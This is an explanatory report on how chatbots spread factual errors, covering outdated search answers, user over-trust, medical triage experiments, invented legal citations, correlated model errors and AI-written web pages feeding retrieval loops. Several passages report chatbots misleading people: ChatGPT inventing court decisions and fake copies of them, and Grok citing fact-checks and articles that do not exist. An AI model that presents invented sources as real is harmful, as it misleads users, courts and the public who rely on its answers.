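Search can also lead a chatbot to information that is out of date. In 2026, Arizona voters had five calendar days after the election to fix a problem with the signature on their ballot. All the models except Gemini gave the older limit of five business days. For an election on Tuesday 3 November, a voter who relied on that answer would have thought the deadline was 10 November, two days after the real one. In the news study, Copilot used a BBC article from 2006 as its source when it told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

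A chatbot needs some knowledge even to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP, which in software usually stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead, and the pages it found wouldn't help even if they were accurate.

Web search may also make chatbots less likely to decline a question. The EBU cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, in which chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard linked the change to the spread of live web search, and found that the chatbots repeated more false information as they stopped declining. In the broadcasters' study, chatbots declined only 17 of 3,113 questions.

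## What harm follows when people believe and repeat wrong answers?

A wrong answer does harm only if someone believes it, acts on it or repeats it, and nobody corrects it in time. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them asked one factual question a week and a hypothetical 2% of the answers were wrong, they would get 24 million wrong answers a week. Most would be harmless, such as a wrong release date for a film.

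Suppose also that users believe half of these answers and act on one in ten of those they believe, and that one in twenty of those actions does damage before anyone notices the mistake. That would make 24 million × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 60,000 harmful answers a week. The last three numbers are guesses, but by this formula, halving the share of errors people believe would prevent as much harm as halving the error rate.

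People are more likely to believe a plausible error than an absurd one, and less likely to check it. A developer who removed only the absurd errors would therefore reduce the harm very little, even though the error rate would fall a good deal.

### Belief

Readers often treat text that is easy to read as more likely to be true. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that this habit made some sense when polished writing took effort and expertise, but chatbots now produce it with almost no effort. In its experiment, 81 people gave fluent false texts an average rating of 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The participants therefore showed no sign that they could tell the two apart, although a study of this size could miss a modest ability to do so.

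In a larger experiment, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and received a false answer, in a style that was more conversational for some participants than for others. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that people found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, but doesn't say how much more.

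Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that people agreed with more of a chatbot's incorrect answers when the chatbot was warmer. A developer who makes a chatbot friendlier may therefore make its errors more harmful, even if they don't become more frequent.

### Checking

Few people open the sources behind an AI answer in ordinary search. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that when a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary in about 1% of visits. Some may have checked elsewhere, and many had no reason to check, but people can't have caught many errors by following those links.

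People check information more when a task gives them the option. Nearly half of the participants who had that option in Liao and Sundar's experiment used it. A small icon warning of possible errors did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a verification button. Where clicking was optional, people who already had doubts may have been more likely to click, which may explain part of that difference.

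An average of one half can also come from two different groups. Yazan and colleagues gave people fact-checking tools and found that some always used them while others never did. The choice depended mainly on the user, so better links would do little to help people who never open them.

Checking every answer would also take a lot of time. Illingworth, the researcher whose paper Claude credited with an invented finding about memory, now asks for the original source every time, which takes about two minutes. At that rate, finding one error takes an average of about 10 minutes if one answer in five is wrong, and 100 minutes if one in fifty is. As chatbots improve, users have less reason to check each answer, so the remaining errors may be more likely to go unnoticed.

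### Acting on medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran one of the few large experiments on what people do with a chatbot's advice. They gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios each and asked them to name the conditions they suspected and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

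The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model mentioned at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
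| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

After these conversations, participants named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action, and most people in every group chose the wrong one.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's first message left out important details. The models also gave bad advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

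Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were on the doctors' list, and 39% of the conditions participants named at the end were, hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But a few caught mistakes and steered the conversation away from them.

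The experiment doesn't measure how often people follow wrong advice, because many failures came from ignoring good advice or leaving out symptoms. The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. Better models might draw out more of the missing details, though *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement in the newer ones' advice.

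Whether medical advice errs toward too little or too much urgency matters as much as how often it errs. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that advises people how urgently to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for care at home. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that recommending too little urgency can delay life-saving treatment, while recommending too much mainly adds to the use of health services.

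Such tests use written cases, so they show what could go wrong but not how many patients were harmed. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* makes this point about a study in which only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers to self-diagnosis questions were correct. The study didn't measure actual misdiagnoses or delays in treatment.

In 2025, doctors in Seattle described one case of this harm in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. A 60-year-old man had read that table salt was bad for him and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. He then went to an emergency department, convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him.

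His blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He became increasingly paranoid, saw and heard things that weren't there, and tried to leave, so the hospital held him for psychiatric treatment. He recovered and went home after three weeks.

The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version, GPT-3.5, what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so if the man received a similar answer, it misled him mainly by omission. Any doctor or pharmacist could have corrected it, but he apparently asked nobody for three months.

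### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments with earlier decisions, cited by name, court and year. A chatbot can produce a citation in this format even when no such decision exists, and a busy lawyer may copy it into a filing. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury claim against an airline.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, describes a case against an airline in which the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal case law. They filed a document citing at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

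In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers cited court cases invented by a chatbot. The lawyers also had to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. The judge punished them more for defending the mistake than for making it. They had an early chance to correct it, but instead they submitted copies of the opinions, which came from the same chatbot as the citations and so couldn't show that the cases were real.

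The fine did not stop others. Charlotin had found 1,455 such decisions worldwide by 17 May 2026, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) lists 1,545 on 4 June. That is an average of five more a day, although some may be older decisions that Charlotin had only just found. With a few exceptions, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and those that an opponent noticed but the court didn't discuss.

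Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from 2026 and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge.

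People can now pick up an invented legal case without opening a chatbot. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

Penalties vary widely, and money is often the smaller part:

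- The European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes, as So (2026) reports in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*.
- A Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) calls this the highest such figure in Canada.
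- A judge removed a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts after three filings with false or inaccurate citations, and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.
- A New York lawyer owed nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already imposed a sanction that ended the case.

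The last two penalties can also hurt clients, who may have to find a new lawyer or may lose a case because of a mistake they knew nothing about. Clients can have much more at stake than money. In New Mexico, a lawyer used fake police testimony generated by ChatGPT in an appeal against a murder conviction. The state's highest court fined the lawyer, as The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports.

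Willison quotes Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who analysed Charlotin's database in 2025 and found that most of the American filings citing invented cases came from people representing themselves. Pfefferkorn points out that most Americans cannot afford a lawyer, so they unsurprisingly turn to free or cheap AI tools. People representing themselves are also less able than lawyers to recognise a bad citation, and may not know where to look it up.

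None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI without a problem. Invented references are also more likely to be caught in court filings than in most other writing, because opposing lawyers have every reason to look up each case.

### Invented references in research

Reviewers of scientific papers rarely look up every reference. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text, reported about 100 invented references in papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They appeared in about 50 of the more than 4,800 papers it had checked, or about 1%.

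An invented reference can spread if other authors copy it. Someone who wants support for a familiar claim may copy a reference from another paper without reading the cited work. The reference then appears in two papers, and a third author has more reason to trust it. Citation indexes may eventually list it too, so looking it up would seem to confirm that the work exists.

False claims attributed to real papers are harder to catch than invented references. Illingworth thinks that chatbots no longer invent whole references, although courts were still dealing with invented cases in November 2026. Some of those filings may have been written with older or weaker models. If someone had cited Illingworth and Jack for the invented finding about memory, an automatic check would have found a real article with the right authors. Readers might then have blamed the two researchers for a claim they never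 made.

### Who pays for the damage?

The lawyers were penalized under an old rule that whoever signs a filing is responsible for its contents. Someone harmed by a false answer may find it harder to hold the chatbot's developer responsible.

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by an American gun-rights group. The summary included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, was accused of embezzling money from the group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and he sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled in OpenAI's favour. Its reasons included that ChatGPT warned users about errors, that the journalist had not believed the claim, and that Walters had not shown any damage. The journalist had quickly found that the claim was false and never published it. Walters would have had a stronger case if a reader had believed the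 accusation and spread it.

A company can less easily blame the software when the chatbot is on its own website. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who had to fly to a funeral, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying the ticket. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot probably didn't use a large language model, but the tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on how the software worked.

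### Asking a second chatbot

Someone who doubts an answer may ask the same chatbot again, or try another one. Both checks work only if the second answer is likely to differ when the first is wrong.

Asking the same model again can be nearly useless as a check on its answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which models answered difficult multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on about three-quarters of the questions, but 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Across all the questions, its most frequent answer was wrong 52% of the time, so consistency was a very weak sign of accuracy.

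Different models also often make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined pairs of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, looking only at questions that both models got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

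Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than other models did. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This may partly be because the questions that good models still get wrong tend to have a plausible wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Shared training text would have the same effect, since two models trained on the same false page can both repeat it.

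These models are now old, but later studies suggest the same pattern. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models in a small study, and two of the Claude models shared confident errors with GPT-4.1 more often than chance would explain. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled students' difficulties in 100 extracts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with human experts' agreed labels. The right label is partly a matter of judgement, so this study is weaker evidence about factual errors.

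Asking a second chatbot can still help. Suppose two chatbots each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64 questions and wrong on 4, and they would give the same wrong answer to about one. When they agreed, they would be right 98% of the time. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so both are wrong on 10 and give the same wrong answer to 6 of those. Both are then right on 70 questions, and when they agree they are right 92% of the time (70 out of 76). That is better than 80%, but the agreement also makes the user more confident in the 6 shared errors.

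Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate. This may be partly because careful people consult more sources. A reliable document would be a better check than another chatbot, because its mistakes are less likely to match the first chatbot's.

Shared errors also remove some of the protection that people get from variety. When one local newspaper prints a false claim, people elsewhere can contradict the readers it misleads, but if millions of people ask the same model the same question, they may all get the same wrong answer. If one system misjudges someone, its competitors may too. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank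 the applicants, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably less suitable for the job, so shared errors don't explain all of the difference.

### Careless speech

Most of the harm described so far has an identifiable victim. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that the larger danger may be harm without an identifiable victim. They use the term "careless speech" for confident, plausible output that contains mistakes, leaves out important context or fails to show uncertainty. Unlike lying, careless speech doesn't require an intention to deceive.

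A slightly wrong summary of a historical event may harm nobody in particular. But Wachter and colleagues argue that if millions of people read and repeat such summaries, the errors could gradually damage science, education and the shared knowledge that democratic debate depends on. The law is poorly suited to this problem because defamation claims require a person whose reputation has suffered, and duties to tell the truth mostly apply to particular professions or settings. The researchers propose a legal duty for developers to reduce careless speech, with open and democratic ways of deciding what counts as true.

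The argument that chatbots' errors reduce public knowledge depends on small errors adding up. They might cancel out, or disappear when readers come across better information. Cancelling out is less likely when many people receive the same mistake. But nobody has measured a decline in public knowledge and traced it to chatbots.

Another reply is that people got things wrong before chatbots existed. Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot may ask a friend, read a forum or believe a video, so the fair comparison is with those sources, not with perfect accuracy. Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory.

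The models could strengthen or weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory. People who heard arguments for the theory rated the model as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard arguments against it. This suggests that true claims are not simply more persuasive. But arguing against the theory produced more large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for it.

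Participants in the experiment also wrote mock social media posts after their conversations. Arguments against the conspiracy theory made these posts considerably more accurate, while arguments for it had little effect. People may be more reluctant to repeat a dubious claim than to believe it, at least when it is a conspiracy theory that others might mock. Without that risk, they would probably be less careful about repeating a wrong date or a made-up statistic.

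Developers can influence which way the persuasion goes. When the researchers told the models to use only accurate information, the models became much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to do so. This instruction helps more against deliberate deception than against careless speech, because a model that has the wrong date for a library will still give it when told to be accurate.

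Costello and colleagues quote a review that found little sign of chatbots acting as a "bullshit generator" on prominent scientific issues. Chatbots are more likely to make errors on rarely mentioned subjects, where users have fewer other sources to consult.

Bean and colleagues' medical experiment compared chatbot users with a control group who could use any source and usually relied on a search engine or their own knowledge. The chatbot users were worse at naming relevant conditions and no better at deciding what to do. Chatbots may compare better for people who have no good alternative, such as tenants who can't afford a lawyer, but a tenant who cites an invented case in a court filing may be worse off than one who cites none.

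## What happens when search feeds a chatbot text that models wrote?

Chatbots trained on the same text can learn the same error, but one chatbot can also pick up another's error through web search. Once the student's local history page gives 1912 as the year the Alder Street library opened, the next chatbot to find the page can link to it as a source. This can happen within days because it doesn't require training a new model.

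The link makes the error more convincing, although the page contains no new evidence. A reader who follows the link will find the same year on the page and can't easily tell that it came from a chatbot.

### Fake news about the royal family

Four connected videos on social media, with thousands of shares and likes between them, claimed that King Charles had used an "ancient Royal power" to freeze the powers of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan. Full Fact's *No, King Charles has not used ancient royal power* explains that no such power exists.

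Other videos claimed that Prince William had challenged Khan over London's priorities. Full Fact's *Prince William has not challenged Sadiq Khan over London’s priorities* found no credible report that he had. The charity strongly suspected that AI had generated the audio, because of its unnatural pauses and odd rhythm.

When Full Fact asked chatbots about the invented Prince William story, Gemini cited fake news articles about royal interventions in London as evidence. A user who checked the links would have found pages that seemed to confirm the answer.

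This case shows the later steps of the loop, from publication to citation. The first step was probably different, because whoever made the videos seems to have invented the stories on purpose. But a search engine can index a deliberate fake in the same way as a chatbot's mistake.

A chatbot's mistake can go straight onto the web through Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk said the company had told its chatbot, Grok, to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Grokipedia's articles often carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok". The American fact-checker PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's articles often came almost entirely from Wikipedia, and that the added material was error-prone and poorly sourced.

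### The older version on Wikipedia

False claims could gain sources this way before chatbots existed. In 2008 an American student added a made-up nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Newspapers began to use the name, and Wikipedia later cited a newspaper article as the source for it.

That loop needed a journalist to copy the name and an editor to add the citation. With a chatbot, software finds the page and links to it within seconds, and can do so for everyone who asks. The Wikipedia error was also easier to trace, because the site keeps a dated public record of every edit. Anyone could see that the name was there before it appeared in the newspapers. A chatbot's answer usually leaves no public record, so if the student's page doesn't mention a chatbot, readers may never find out where 1912 came from.

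### How much web text do models write?

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, cite an estimate by their own company, Graphite, that AI now writes as many new online articles as people do. The estimate covers only new articles, not all the text on the web, much of which is older.

Druck and Smith also checked the pages that ChatGPT cited when it searched the web to answer about 1,000 questions. GPTZero's detector classified 38.9% of these pages as wholly or partly machine-written in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. In June the share was 45.8% for questions that compare products, places or people, and 27.5% for more general questions, such as how to improve your personal branding. Most of the questions were comparisons, which attract a lot of marketing, so the overall figure may be too high for ordinary searches. It also covers only the pages ChatGPT cited, not everything a search engine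 would show.

The published margin of error is about one percentage point either way, but it allows only for the choice of pages. The detector can also flag a page that a person wrote, or miss one that a model wrote. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of human pages and misses a share *m* of machine-written ones, the true share is

(flagged share − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

Druck and Smith don't give error rates for the detector on these pages. The ones in this table are invented, to show how much they matter:

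| Human pages wrongly flagged | Machine-written pages missed | True share if the detector flags 42.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 42.7% |
| 1% | 30% | 60.4% |
| 5% | 10% | 44.4% |
| 20% | 5% | 30.3% |

The true figure could therefore lie well outside the published margin. Druck and Smith note that detectors can be accurate on purely machine-written text, but easily misclassify text that comes from new models or has been deliberately disguised. Researchers know less about how well detectors work on text that a person has edited.

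Machine-written pages can be accurate. Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026) reports that false content generated by AI makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Fact checkers choose claims that look doubtful, so this figure can't be used to estimate how much of the web is machine-written or how much machine-written text is wrong.

### Filling the search results

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated what happens to search as machine-written pages multiply. They work for Naver, a South Korean company that runs a search engine. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from a standard test collection and used Google to find ten pages for each. A small model, GPT-5-nano, then wrote 20 more pages per question, in two versions:

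- For the search-optimised pages, it combined information from a random selection of the original pages and worked in keywords that would help the result rank well. Content farms, which publish cheap articles to attract visitors, might do the same.
- For the harmful pages, it wrote clickbait without seeing the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones.

The researchers tested each kind separately. They added one machine-written page per question in each of 20 rounds, until these made up 20 of the 30 available pages. One of two rankers chose the top ten pages, and GPT-5-nano used them to answer the question. The first ranker was BM25, an established formula that scores a page by how often it contains the question's words, giving more weight to rare words. The second was GPT-5-nano itself. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, compared the answers with the known ones.

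| Pages added | Ranker | Machine-written share of top ten at the end | Machine-written share of citations at the end | Correct answers, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-optimised | BM25 | 81% | 87% | 68.2% → 67.7% |
| Search-optimised | Language model | 80% | 82% | 68.4% → 70.2% |
| Harmful | BM25 | 19% | 0.5% | 68.2% → 65.6% |
| Harmful | Language model | 0.1% | 0% | 68.4% → 67.9% |

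Both rankers gave the search-optimised pages about 80% of the places, compared with the 67% expected from rankers with no preference. The answers in this part of the study didn't become less accurate. Yu and colleagues call the change a collapse in source diversity, but they infer this from the share of machine-written pages and didn't measure how many independent sources remained.

The stable accuracy isn't very surprising. By the researchers' test, 67% of the search-optimised pages were correct, compared with 52% of the original ones. Every added page also drew on the originals, never on earlier machine-written pages, so an error couldn't pass from one generation of pages to the next the way the student's wrong date would in the loop.

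The harmful pages ranked much lower. Even with BM25, they took only about two of the top ten places, and the answering model almost never cited them. Accuracy with BM25 fell by 2.6 points, but some of that may be chance. Accuracy also varied with the other ranker, between 66.6% and 69.0% in the reported rounds, even though hardly any harmful pages reached its top ten.

One defence is a ranker that suppresses poor pages, and the language model suppressed the harmful ones almost perfectly. But it needs much more computing power than BM25, and it let search-optimised pages dominate the results, although about a third of those were incorrect. The harmful pages were also easier to reject because the model that wrote them wasn't given the original pages or their keywords. The ranker may have rejected them because they matched the questions badly, not because they were false. The study didn't test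 a neat, relevant page that gives 1912, which would be harder to reject.

### A model that retrieves its own answers

Druck and Smith studied a narrower problem, in which a model retrieves articles based on its own earlier answers. They asked GPT-5.2 "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" ten times, giving it the same web pages as sources each time. All ten answers mentioned Kai Cenat, five mentioned xQc and two mentioned Squeezie. The researchers then had the model expand one answer into an article, replaced one of the web pages with it, and asked the question ten more times.

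They repeated this, and by the fifth round every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc was now in every answer, and Ninja, a frequent choice at first, was in none. Nine separate runs of the simulation ended with different names.

Druck and Smith ran 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions, and 79.6% of them ended in what they call collapse. A comparison question has collapsed when all ten answers name the same things, and a general question has collapsed when a model judges every pair of answers it examines to be paraphrases. The table shows the share of questions that had collapsed at the start and end of simulations using ChatGPT's version of GPT-5.2.

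| What happened to the model's own articles | 101 comparison questions | 57 general questions |
|---|---|---|
| They replaced all the sources each round | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| One replaced a source each round | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| They joined a pool that the system searched | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

The search pool is the most realistic arrangement because the new articles compete with the original pages. In a larger test of it, with 742 other comparison questions, the share rose from 7% to 74%. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed on most questions when the researchers replaced one source at a time.

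When one of the model's own articles had replaced one of the five to ten sources, 23% of the comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 29% when its articles had replaced every source. In the round with one replacement, the model cited 38.9% of its own articles, 9.4% of the other machine-written pages and 7.4% of the human-written ones. Its own articles tended to answer the question more directly, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. Among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, it still cited 38% of its own and 13% of the others. Druck and Smith suspect that models favour their own work, but can't tell whether this is because of the content or the style.

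The study measured how much variety the answers lost, not whether they were false. Druck and Smith left out factual questions with one correct answer because the answers to those should already agree. But the chatbot gives several different years in answer to the library question. If it wrote the first article from its stored knowledge, it would choose a wrong year about three times in four. Later answers might then settle on that year if dates behave like lists of streamers, which the experiment didn't test.

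The effect may also be weaker on the real web. The simulated articles answered the exact question the model would be asked again, and nobody else published anything new. At the start, the detector classified about 40% of the original sources for the comparison questions as machine-written, yet only 3% of those questions had collapsed. Druck and Smith don't claim to have shown that collapse is already happening outside their simulations.

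Search engines could try to filter out machine-written pages, but the filter would need to be extremely good, because one missed article can start a collapse. It would also let through an article that a person wrote from a chatbot's list of recommendations, and it would remove accurate machine-written pages along with bad ones.

Another defence is to favour varied sources, for example by dropping pages that nearly duplicate each other. This helps only if different and relevant pages exist. Ten pages can also look different and still take their information from the same answer. When sources agree because they are right, adding a page that disagrees makes the search results less accurate. If the library opened in 1921, for example, the results shouldn't include a page that says 1908 just for variety.

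### Models that read one another

Different models can also become more alike by reading each other's text. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, tested this with three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. They began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, split almost equally between positive, neutral and negative. In each round, every model read a random half of the available posts and wrote 40 one-sentence answers about Bitcoin's future. The researchers then added one answer from each model to the posts. By round 60, the models had written 180 of the 200 posts.

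To compare the answers, the researchers used a program that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. They averaged the numbers for each model and combined the distances between the three averages into one measure, which fell from just over 20 to about 5. By then the three models gave nearly the same answer, and each model's own 40 answers varied much less. Wang and colleagues also prove that a much simpler statistical system converges in a similar way.

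This experiment also measured only variety, because nobody can know yet whether a prediction about Bitcoin's long-term prospects is true. Some of the convergence may have come from the growing number of posts each model read. At first each read only ten, which could differ a lot from those the others read. By the end each read about 100, and samples of that size tend to resemble each other more. But if chatbots converge like this on the real web, asking a second one becomes a weaker check, even when its developer used different training data.

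### Do corrections reach chatbots?

Search can give a chatbot a fact check as easily as a false claim. To see whether it does, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its articles about them. Multiple models gave misinformation at both stages.

In one case, videos imitated the voice of Sky News's political editor, Beth Rigby. According to the videos, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had said that "the UK has lost its moral compass", and the British prime minister at the time, Keir Starmer, had banned him from the country. Full Fact found no evidence for the quotation, and there was no ban. Grok repeated the invented quotation and later corrected it in an answer that contained a new error.

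When a corrected answer cited one of Full Fact's articles, the article had very probably prompted the correction. Without the citation, the answer could also have changed by chance or after an update to the model. A firmer test would leave some false claims without a fact check for comparison, but that would conflict with a fact-checking charity's purpose. Full Fact's count of 39 major errors is not an error rate, so it doesn't show what share of corrections fail.

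Corrections take time to appear and to spread. In a June 2025 case described by the Portuguese broadcaster RTP, NewsGuard found that six of 11 chatbots stated a false claim as fact six days after it first appeared online. NewsGuard says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that chatbots' answers to a false claim can change as debunks appear.

Chatbots do better with falsehoods that fact checkers have had time to address. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. In such cases a chatbot can interrupt the loop. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and people can see them without choosing to ask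 a chatbot.

Giving chatbots evidence that people have already selected can help corrections get through. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models judging claims from stored knowledge alone scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Extra reasoning raised this by just 0.06, and built-in web search wasn't enough either, while high-quality, curated evidence helped more. But curated evidence can't cover a claim that nobody has examined yet, and fact checkers are unlikely to write about the opening date of a small library.

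Dates on pages can also help, because a system that favors newer pages is more likely to use a correction than the story it corrects. But when a false claim first appears, the false page is the newest, and every later copy has a fresh date. The student's page would be newer than the library's own history page, so a system that always used the newest page would answer 1912.

### Tracing a claim to its first source

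In October 2025 the American news channel MSNBC showed an aerial shot, and thousands of users of the social network X asked Grok where it came from. For much of a week, Grok said the footage was from 2017. Senator Ted Cruz and others then accused MSNBC of lying. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* traced the claim and found that the "multiple fact-checks" behind it did not exist. Grok had also relied on a community note, a correction that X users can write, but this one was only a proposal that had passed no checks and gave no evidence for the date. Two days after the wrong answers, Grok gave the right year.

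Tracing works well here because there was something to find. A chatbot could do some of this itself by looking for the earliest page that makes a claim and checking what evidence that page gives. In the library example, it would follow the student's page back and find no source for 1912. It would still have to decide what to do next, since many true statements on the web also lack a source.

Yu and colleagues similarly propose that search engines could record where a page's information comes from and flag fluent text with few sources before indexing it. They didn't test this idea. A page by a careful person who copied a chatbot's error could pass this check, especially if it cited sources for everything else. So could a page with many invented references, unless the system opened them all.

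Such a page can be difficult to correct. *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes an attempt to remove a Grokipedia passage about an event that never happened. Grok had supported the passage with articles that don't exist. Grokipedia rejected one request, saying the edit might harm neutrality without clearly improving the article.

Savage thinks encyclopedias are generally right to be cautious about edits like this. If an article gives the wrong date for the attack on Pearl Harbor, anyone can point to a source with the right one. But reliable sources rarely state that an invented event did not happen, or that a newspaper did not publish a particular article. Savage suggested trying again, citing a US Justice Department press release that gave the date of a real plea agreement connected with one of the invented details. There might be no such document for a wholly invented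 event.

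## What happens when models are trained on text that models wrote?

Search can spread a chatbot's wrong answer within days, but the answer stays on a web page. If a developer trains the next model on that page, the error can enter the model's weights. The model could then say, without searching, that the Alder Street library opened in 1912, so the reader would have no link to check.

One model-written page will probably have no effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens. Researchers worry more about model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety that can occur if earlier models wrote much of each new generation's training text.

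### How copying loses information

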